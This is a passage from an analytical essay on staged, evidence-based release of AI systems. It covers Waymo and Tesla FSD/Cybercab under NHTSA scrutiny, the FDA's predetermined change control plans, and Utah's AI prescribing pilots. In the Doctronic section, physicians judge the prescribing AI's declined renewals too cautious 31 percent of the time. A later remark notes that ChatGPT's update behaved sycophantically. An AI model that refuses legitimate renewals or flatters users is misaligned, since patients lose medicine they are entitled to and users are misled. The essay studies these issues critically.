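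The school bus problem calls for an obvious fix to the software, but also a larger fix to the safety argument. Waymo would have to explain why its tests of the August version did not include a wait beside a school bus long enough for the software to drive on, and which other existing rules a new prediction method might disrupt. The argument would also need a claim about the answers Waymo's remote assistants give.

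Iterative assurance requires someone to identify the uncertainty in advance and restrict the system until the risk is tolerable despite it. Without this requirement, which separates it from the practice of app developers, it could easily become an excuse for releasing systems too early. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.2.2 Managing assurance deficits*, guidance from the University of York, recommends extra restrictions where uncertainty is high. Developers can then relax them as they learn from operation, without exposing anyone to intolerable risk.

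Waymo broadly follows this pattern, but on freeways it has relaxed the restrictions too soon. Miles are a poor measure of readiness for roadworks, because most miles contain none. If the cars wrongly entered one closure in every 1,000 before the June repair, then by the 3/*n* bound they would have to handle about 3,000 closures correctly to show that the repair had made any difference. Waymo could encounter many of these closures with a trained driver behind the wheel before returning to freeways without one. That would be slow and expensive, though less so than a ban.

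Relaxing too soon will also become riskier as Waymo's fleet grows. Claims Journal cites reports that the company plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At about 1,000 miles a week each, roughly the fleet's pace in October 2025, they would match the company's entire driverless mileage in 14 weeks. If a fault took eight weeks to correct, as the school bus fault did, the cars would drive 160 million miles with it instead of 16 million.

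## Tesla's driver-assistance releases and the Cybercab

Waymo has trained drivers supervise its software when it tests on a new kind of road, while Tesla relies on its customers to do this. Since 2020 Tesla has released successive versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to cars that people already own, on the condition that the owner watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. No one else has come as close to developing a potentially lethal machine the way companies develop consumer software. In September 2026 Tesla also began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so they can't take over the driving.

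### From beta test to Cybercab

Tesla released the first FSD beta to a small group of customers in October 2020. A year later it began admitting owners whose cars had recorded careful driving, starting with about 1,000 who had a perfect score on Tesla's own scale. This was a sensible way to limit the harm from early failures, because careful drivers are more likely to catch the software's mistakes. For the same reason, the early results were a poor guide to what would happen once less careful drivers joined.

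In the same month, Tesla released an update that made some cars brake for obstacles that did not exist, and it began removing the update within a day.

By November 2022 anyone in North America who had paid for FSD could use it. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could go straight from a turn-only lane or pass a stop sign without fully stopping. The remedy was another remote update. But when NHTSA opened a new investigation in October 2025, its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 11 reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for through traffic. The hazard is the same, though the underlying fault may be different because Tesla had largely rebuilt the software in the meantime.

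Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using ordinary Model Ys, each with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began removing these monitors from some cars. Tesla started its Cybercab service in Austin on September 3. According to ABC13 Houston's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026), Tesla sent out dozens of the two-seaters, and its ordinary robotaxis were by then also operating in five other cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

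### How the fleet improves the software

Tesla's development cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. Customers' cars record video and driving data, particularly when a driver takes over or crashes, and send selected recordings to Tesla.
2. Engineers use the recordings to train a neural network. Since early 2024 this network has turned camera images into steering and pedal commands, with few hand-written rules in between.
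3. They try the new version in simulation and in employees' cars.
4. They send it over the internet to some customers, then to more if no serious problem appears.
5. The new version produces new recordings, and the cycle starts again.

This method's main strength is the size of the fleet. Millions of cars will meet situations that test designers would not think of, and some will meet the same situation repeatedly. For example, several cars using FSD ran a red light at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there. That does not show whether the fix also helped at other intersections, which is harder to determine for a neural network than for a program with a rule about traffic lights.

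Tesla can learn only from failures it recognises. When NHTSA asked it to find traffic violations in its records, keyword searches returned so much irrelevant material that 8,313 records still needed manual review in January, according to a Tesla filing published by NHTSA (2026). In a separate investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust, Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA concludes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that these limitations could have led to under-reporting.

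Tesla has not always responded quickly. One of the crashes in that investigation killed a pedestrian on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report on the crash in June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras cannot see properly. That work began seven months after the crash, whereas Waymo finished its school bus repair in eight weeks. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified.

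### Customers as the safeguard

Tesla classes FSD (Supervised), the version it sells to owners, as partial automation, so the driver must pay full attention and remains responsible for everything the car does. The driver serves as the safeguard, as the safety trips and safety pilot did on the X-62A, and can see a pedestrian the software has missed. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor something for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

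A study IIHS published in 2024 found that drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, learned how its attention warnings worked and fitted other activities around them. IIHS lent 14 people a Tesla, and in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings. They usually responded within seconds, often with a nudge of the wheel. The sample was small, and half of the warnings went to people who did have a hand on the wheel. But NHTSA also found evidence of misuse in crashes. When it closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Training and pay do not guarantee attention either, since the test driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe had been looking at a phone.

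Better software can make drivers less attentive, which weakens the safeguard they provide. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and a wary driver catches 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. The car then crashes once every million miles. If Tesla made the software ten times better, it would make a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for the average American driver. That driver might come to trust the car and catch only 99 of every 100 mistakes, so the car would still crash once every million miles. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the newest version would let drivers text in some traffic, which in effect relaxes the safeguard because of the software's record.

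Some FSD mistakes leave even an attentive driver too little time to correct them. If FSD swings into the path of an oncoming car 300 feet away, and both cars are going 45 miles an hour, they will meet in 2.3 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to understand what is happening has 0.8 seconds left to steer back. NHTSA is therefore asking whether some of FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision" when the driver does not expect them.

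NHTSA reviewed crashes in poor visibility and found that FSD either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says the drivers may have been unaware that they were responsible for intervening. The investigation also covers Tesla's 2024 decision to change the relevant alert from red to yellow and remove its sound, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

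### What Tesla's safety figures compare

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot technology on, compared with one every 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it and one every 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. In November 2025 it began publishing separate figures for FSD (Supervised), reporting about 5.1 million miles between major collisions, compared with roughly 700,000 for the average driver. If these comparisons were fair, the technology would make driving seven to nine times safer than average.

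Road type alone can produce much of such a gap. Suppose the software and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash every 4 million miles on highways and one every million on city streets. If 90 percent of the software's miles are on highways and only 30 percent of the humans' are, the software will average 3.1 million miles between crashes and the humans 1.3 million. Splitting the figures by road type helps, but drivers also tend to take over when a road looks difficult, which leaves the software with the easier miles on every kind of road.

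Teslas are also newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking, and their owners are not a random sample of drivers. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, reanalysed some of Tesla's earlier figures and found that Autopilot's advantage over manually driven Teslas shrank when he adjusted for highway driving and disappeared when he also adjusted for drivers' ages.

Tesla's crash count has relied on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint. NHTSA noted in 2024 that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, so comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would make Teslas look more than five times safer than other cars even if they were equally safe. Outsiders have had trouble checking how far Tesla's national averages correct for this.

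Tesla could answer most of these objections with data it probably has. It sends each update to some owners before others. If it chose the first group at random, it could run an A/B test, comparing all crashes among owners who had the update with all crashes among those still waiting, whether or not FSD was on at the time.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together, so every crash that a driver prevents by grabbing the wheel would make the software look safer. That is the right figure for someone deciding whether to use FSD with full attention, but a Cybercab passenger can learn very little from it because the car has no driver to intervene.

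### What NHTSA is investigating

NHTSA has several inquiries into Tesla's driving software. The inquiry into poor visibility is the furthest advanced. It became an engineering analysis in March, which Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026) describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The newest inquiry concerns a petition citing videos of the company's robotaxis, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). In July, the agency closed a four-year inquiry into sudden braking because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

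| Subject | Cars covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in glare, fog and dust | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD running red lights and entering opposing lanes | 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation since October 2025 |
| Late crash reports by Tesla | Not applicable | Audit |
| How Tesla certified the Cybercab | About 1,000 | Audit since September 2026 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Petition under review since October 2026 |
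| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | Closed in July 2026 |

The visibility case may test the limits of remote updates. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Its answers to NHTSA included an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and in July the agency asked for everything connected with that document. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers believed. But if these crashes happen because cameras cannot see through glare or dust, new software can make the car slow down or warn the driver sooner, but it cannot add the missing sensor.

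The red-light inquiry began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The count has since reached at least 80, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. Most of these are owners' complaints, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many red lights FSD has handled correctly. In the visibility case, NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would make it possible to calculate incidents per mile.

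Individual crashes are hard to interpret because Tesla withholds many details. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them, killing both Tesla drivers. Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but blacked out the account of each crash and the software version as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further redacted records in November.

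Companies must report a crash if the driver-assistance system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a reported crash was not necessarily the system's fault. After a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without that finding, many people would have blamed the software. Because of Tesla's secrecy, the public can't tell such cases from crashes in which the software failed.

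### Self-certification and approval before sale

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards and seek a recall. The standards cover things like brakes, mirrors and airbags. None of them includes a test of how well software drives, so even a valid certification would not show that a Cybercab can recognise a school bus.

One existing standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and the Cybercab has no pedals. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption when its design cannot meet a rule, but Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets all *applicable* standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the audit will consider how far this depended on deciding that some standards do not apply. The pedal is there so that a person can stop the car, and someone should have to show what now does that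 job, even if it is reasonable to argue that a rule written for drivers makes no sense in a car without one.

NHTSA opened the audit on the day the service began and later sent Tesla 21 requests to be answered under oath. Tesla answered by the October 30 deadline. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the reply is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA has the evidence and may find it convincing, but passengers have been riding during the audit.

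In Europe, a national authority must examine and approve a vehicle or system before the manufacturer can sell it. For a new technology, the authority can grant provisional approval, which other countries may accept while the EU decides. The Dutch authority, the RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under a UN regulation on driver assistance. Nearly a dozen countries have followed, and Italy is the most populous to begin a rollout, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing 65 percent of the population.

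Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company has renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, is awaiting EU approval. Two meetings have passed without a vote, and the next is on December 15. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Germany's transport minister wants approval quickly. A *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road safety group, says a vote is possible at the December meeting, but *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes first.

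The version of FSD that the RDW approved could exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November the RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this margin to 10 percent. Where the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, the cut lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 55 and reduces the energy of an impact at top speed by almost half. A regulator can evidently examine a system in advance and still approve something that others find hard to defend. But the system needed other governments' agreement before it reached their roads, which gave them some leverage. They had little public evidence to go on, because the RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

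### The argument that delay costs lives

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, nearly all of them in crashes involving human drivers. If software can prevent some of these deaths, more people will die for each year that testing delays its release. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled hundreds of possible futures, comparing the sale of driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the futures over 15 years, and in all of them over 30. In many, the difference was more than half a million lives.

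To get from there to the conclusion that a company should release its cars now, one has to accept five premises:

1. People will use the cars in place of human driving, and on a large scale.
2. The cars are already somewhat safer than the drivers they replace.
3. Releasing them makes them improve sooner.
4. Early crashes will not set the technology back by more than the release gains.
5. It is acceptable to expose people who have not agreed to the risk.

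If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 400 deaths a year, so delaying them by five years would lead to about 2,000 more deaths. If they were 10 percent more dangerous, releasing them five years early would also lead to about 2,000 more deaths. A 10 percent difference in either direction is very hard to detect. Human drivers would cause about 270 deaths over 25 billion miles, and that count would typically vary by about 16 in either direction by chance. A 10 percent reduction, or 27 fewer deaths, therefore only begins to stand out at around that distance.

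Kalra and Groves assume that the cars are safer than human drivers at release. They object to waiting for nearly perfect cars, not to waiting for evidence. In practice a company needs a large margin of safety, partly because it cannot demonstrate a small one. Waymo could demonstrate its reduction in serious crashes because the reduction is so large. Tesla has published nothing comparable for its driverless cars. Its figures for supervised driving cannot fill the gap, and Kalra and Groves's RAND model concerns cars that drive themselves.

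The claim that release speeds up improvement has better support. FSD has gone from an unreliable beta to a car without a steering wheel in six years, and the recordings from customers' cars must have helped. But a company can collect recordings while a human drives, and can try new software in shadow mode. It can then use a smaller fleet with trained drivers to learn how other road users react to the software. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020, the same month Tesla's beta began. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars carry more sensors and keep to mapped areas, but it shows that testing on customers is not the only way to develop a driverless car.

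Cruise never recovered from the public reaction to one badly handled crash, but Waymo survived, and so far Tesla has too. A company that releases early risks its competitors' reputations as well as its own, and also the lives that its competitors' cars might save.

### Bystanders

A Tesla owner who turns on FSD has accepted some risk, though perhaps without understanding it. NHTSA is asking Tesla about 15 marketing statements that may have suggested more automation than the car has. Phillip Eastman, who had accepted no such risk, died when a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey, and Tesla's data showed that the car's driver assistance was engaged, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*.

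Tesla's defenders can fairly reply that nobody asks pedestrians to approve learners, elderly drivers or anyone else who is more dangerous than average behind the wheel. People on the road impose risks on each other and mostly accept this because they benefit from driving too. If a car is safer than the driver it replaces, the pedestrian is better off and has little to complain about.

That last point is the strongest, but it depends on who is safer. Suppose that of every 100 people who die on the roads, 80 are in cars and 20 are on foot or on bicycles. If a system cut deaths in cars to 65 but raised deaths outside them to 25, total deaths would fall by 10 percent while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose by 25 percent. A camera system that is excellent on highways but poor at detecting people in low sun could have roughly this effect, and a total for all crashes would not show it.

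Society also limits the risks that drivers may impose. Learners have to pass a test set by a legislature that answers to pedestrians as well as drivers. The nearest equivalent for FSD is the European process, in which governments have to vote. In the United States, Tesla decides when its software is ready, and the public's representatives look into it afterwards.

Bystanders cannot each give consent, so the most they can expect is that someone acting for them sees good evidence and can refuse on their behalf. For the Cybercab, that evidence might not take long to gather. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the 3/*n* bound, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show with 95 percent confidence that the Cybercab was no worse than those drivers on similar streets. If all 1,000 cars drove 1,000 miles a week, that would take 14 weeks.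 Tesla could have gathered some of this evidence before carrying passengers by using trained drivers who could take the wheel, but the Cybercab's design does not allow this.

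## FDA update plans and Utah's prescribing pilots

Tesla decides for itself when its driving software is ready for the public. In the United States, a medical device maker usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device that could seriously harm a patient, and must apply again before changing it significantly. This protects patients but slows improvement. Regulators have recently tried two ways of letting companies iterate within limits. The FDA can approve a device's future changes in advance, and Utah lets AI systems prescribe medicines under close supervision, which it relaxes as results come in.

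### Approving changes in advance

Software that reads medical scans may improve if its maker retrains it on more scans. If each retraining needs a new application, the maker has a reason to leave the old model in use even when it has a better one. The FDA's remedy is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should contain three things:

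1. a description of the planned changes
2. the method for developing, validating and introducing them
3. an assessment of their impact.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found that the earlier version differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general and not only machine learning. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a plan can accompany an application by any of the main routes to market, including the one for the highest-risk devices.

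### A plan for a brain scanner's software

Suppose a program examines CT scans of the head and moves any that seem to show bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, but a patient with a bleed might otherwise wait for hours. The FDA has authorised the program for adults, on evidence that it finds at least 90 percent of bleeds. With invented numbers, the plan might say:

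- Permitted change: the maker may retrain the network on scans from more models of scanner, for the same patients and the same purpose.
- Method: the maker tests each new version on 500 scans with confirmed bleeds and 500 without, all from hospitals that supplied no training data.
- Pass threshold: the new version finds at least 462 of the 500 bleeds and raises no more false alarms than the current version.
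- Introduction: a few hospitals receive the new version first, and the maker keeps the old one ready.

Finding 450 bleeds in the test would be exactly 90 percent, but a network that finds slightly less than 90 percent in the long run could do that by luck. A network with a long-run rate of exactly 90 percent has about a 4 percent chance of finding 462 or more.

If a retrained version finds 470 bleeds and passes the false-alarm test, the maker can release it without asking the FDA. If it finds 455, the maker has to keep working on it, even though it may be better than the version in use. If the maker wants the program to look for blood clots too, or to read children's scans, it has to apply again however well the new version scores, because the plan doesn't describe either change.

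The maker would also have to apply again if it wanted radiologists to skip scans the program marks as clear, even if the network and its score stayed the same. Currently, a bleed the program misses causes a delay, but it might never be found if no radiologist read the scan.

The plan commits the maker to its threshold in advance, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-4o. But a threshold is less useful if the maker can keep testing new versions until one passes. If it tested 20 versions that each find only 90 percent of bleeds, using new scans each time, there would be a better than even chance that at least one would pass. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts, or at least requires the maker to record them all. Even a good plan can't include a test that nobody has thought of, so one written for ChatGPT in 2024 might well have left out a test for flattery.

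### Hospitals differ, and they change

A network can pass the test and still work badly at a particular hospital, perhaps because that hospital has an older scanner. Suppose the 500 bleeds include 100 from each of five hospitals. If the new version finds 96 at each of four hospitals and 78 at the other, it finds 462 in total and passes, even though it misses 22% of the bleeds at that last hospital.

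The maker could require the new version to pass at every hospital. But with only 100 bleeds from each, a network would have to find at least 96 to show with 95 percent confidence that it finds more than 90 percent there. A network that finds 94 percent everywhere would have only a 28 percent chance of doing this at any one hospital, so good versions would nearly always fail somewhere. To avoid this, the maker would need far more scans from each hospital, and a small hospital may not have them. An easier precaution is for each hospital to run the new version in shadow mode for a while before relying on it.

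Performance can also drift without any change to the software, because a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. A change control plan covers the maker's changes to the device, not changes in its surroundings. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model can get worse without any obvious failure, while the usual measures of system health stay normal.

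Monitoring should work well for the brain scan program, because a radiologist reads each scan and soon provides the correct answer. If a hospital sees 200 bleeds a year and the program's detection rate falls from 92 to 84 percent, the program will miss about 16 bleeds in six months instead of 8. That is enough to raise suspicion if somebody compares its results with the radiologists' reports. Otherwise, the only sign will be about one extra missed bleed every three weeks.

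Reports of harm are a much weaker form of monitoring. Manufacturers have to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, but somebody first has to suspect the device. If a patient dies after waiting two hours with a bleed that the program missed, the staff may attribute the death to the bleed alone. A device with no reports against it may therefore still be causing harm that is mistaken for the effects of illness.

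A regulator that approves changes to an AI in advance relies on someone to notice when they go wrong, but there is limited evidence that monitoring works as well in practice as it should in theory. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit AI in use. Many propose a design or a prototype, and fewer test one in realistic conditions or over a long period. The review covers many industries, so hospitals may do better.

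Systems that write free text are harder to fit into an update plan. The brain scan program has a pass mark because each scan in the test either shows a bleed or doesn't. A system that writes the radiologist's whole report could find the bleed but put it on the wrong side of the brain, or describe a change since an earlier scan that never took place. Two correct reports may use completely different words, so a person or another AI has to judge each one. The maker can count the kinds of error it knows about, but retraining may introduce a new kind. One alternative is to let the system converse freely but strictly limit what it can do as a result, which is roughly what Utah has tried.

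### AI renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The main purpose, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

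The first prescribing pilot, run by a company called Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. A renewal goes as follows:

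1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.
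5. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI approved the renewal, may also refer it to a physician.

Under the original agreement, a physician would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every decision after it was made. They would then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Pooling all the medicines was a mistake because the list includes both vitamins and drugs that prevent blood clots, apixaban and rivaroxaban. If those two drugs made up 4 percent of the first 250 prescriptions, they would account for only ten, and ten prescriptions without an error rule out only error rates above 26 percent. The Office now advances each group of medicines separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart medicine that can cause dangerous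 heart rhythms.

With 250 faultless cases in a group, the bound falls to about 1.2 percent, which is still high for a blood thinner. Taking too much can cause fatal bleeding, and running out can cause a stroke, so the AI can do serious harm by either approving or refusing a renewal.

### The first results

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

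Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time.

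The 97 percent agreement rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because a second physician reviewed a case only if the first had doubts. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. To measure how often physicians disagree with each other, Doctronic would also need second opinions on some of the renewals that the first physician accepted. All the reviewers in these results worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

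A more serious problem with using agreement to measure safety is that the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician might agree that a blood thinner was appropriate, and the case would count as a success. Reviewers who could see the patient's full health record would catch some of these errors. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot. It weighed the advantages against routine practice in the United States, where clinicians often renew prescriptions with incomplete information. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to allow the AI, but it doesn't make the agreement rate any more informative about safety.

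When Doctronic's AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians thought it was too cautious 31 percent of the time. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, said it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could help patients who would otherwise go without their medicine. But the tuned system would approve cases that the old one sent to a physician, and the old system's record offers the least reassurance about those cases.

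Utah's stages are based on numbers of patients and prescriptions, whereas an FDA plan requires testing of each new version. Utah could borrow from the FDA by requiring Doctronic to describe its tuning in advance and pass a fixed test on the borderline cases, or else return to having a physician approve them. The earlier results would then be a much better guide to the new version. The FDA could follow Utah in making a plan's later changes depend on what monitoring found after the earlier ones.

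In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians approving every renewal. Doctronic has therefore shown that its AI usually agrees with its physicians, but not yet what happens when they stop checking renewals in advance.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, argues that delay also causes harm. He attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and about 30 percent of that problem to difficulties in getting prescriptions filled. An AI that renews prescriptions cannot solve some of those difficulties, such as the price of the medicine. But the argument has some force, and it is strongest for medicines like blood thinners, for which a wrong decision is also most dangerous.

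### New prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions. The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne in adults. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*).

The AI can prescribe only a few topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe pills. Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, block the AI or bring in a physician if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

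| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Start a new one |
| Medicines | About 190, mostly for chronic conditions | A few skin treatments |
| Physicians approve beforehand | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | The first 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
| Physicians review afterwards | The next 1,000 patients | Every patient up to about the 500th |
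| Later checks | 5 to 10 percent a month | 10 percent a month, and every reported side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops and the state's written approval. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription. This is a good form of rollback because physicians did this work before the AI and can still do it.

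Patients in both pilot programs know that they are dealing with an AI and can ask for a physician. They have agreed to the risk more clearly than anyone in the aviation or road cases, apart from the test pilots. Nolla's agreement with Utah, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

But patients cannot easily judge the evidence themselves, so it also matters who judges it for them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had not learned of the Doctronic agreement in time, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more. The two have since set up a working group, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that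 board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

Some physicians want more than consultation. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who said that with the Doctronic pilot Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but they want it held to standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. That seems right for an AI that can prescribe many medicines, but it would be excessive for one limited to three or four skin treatments, because most of what a doctor has to learn would never be needed.

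### What 100 and 500 patients can show

Under the 3/*n* bound, seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients rules out rates above about 3 percent, and seeing none in 500 rules out rates above 0.6 percent.

Even these figures slightly overstate the AI's safety, because two physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions. If those patients come to no harm, that shows the AI and two physicians are safe together, much as Tesla's figures for supervised driving measure the software and the driver. Only about 400 of the 500 patients will have received a prescription on the AI's decision alone, which gives a bound of 0.75 percent.

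The physicians' disagreements in the first stage are evidence about the AI itself, but the AI needs only 95 percent agreement to pass. It would still pass if physicians rejected five of 100 prescriptions, even though its true rejection rate could then be as high as about 10 percent.

Nolla also tested its AI on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, according to Zaid Fadul, its chief medical adviser. If every result had been correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.03 percent for patients like those in the test. Fadul did not give an error rate. A test on past cases also cannot show how patients would have reacted to treatments they never received.

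Whether these bounds are good enough depends on the harm.

- Irritated skin is common with these treatments, appears within weeks and usually clears up when the patient stops. If the AI chose too strong a treatment for one patient in 200, a few people would have sore faces and could report it at their weekly check-in. A few hundred patients are plenty to find out whether this happens too often.
- A severe allergic reaction might occur in one patient in 10,000. There is about a 95 percent chance that 500 patients would include none, so the pilot can say almost nothing about whether the AI makes such reactions more likely.
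- A skin cancer can look like a spot that will not heal. Suppose one user in 5,000 has a cancer that the AI treats as acne. There is a 90 percent chance that the first 500 patients would include no such case, but if 100,000 people used the service, there would be about 20.

The missed cancer is the most worrying of the three because the reviewing physicians see the same photographs as the AI and may make the same mistake. The follow-up offers better protection, since Nolla refers patients to a clinician if their treatment isn't working. This helps only if the patient keeps checking in and the clinician reconsiders the diagnosis instead of trying a stronger cream.

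The monthly sample is also better suited to common, mild errors. Suppose Nolla treats 1,000 people a month and an update causes the AI to choose the wrong treatment for 10 of them. A 10 percent sample would miss all 10 in about one month out of three. Taking another month to catch the error is tolerable for acne treatment, but it would not be for wrong doses of a blood thinner.

### What the short list adds

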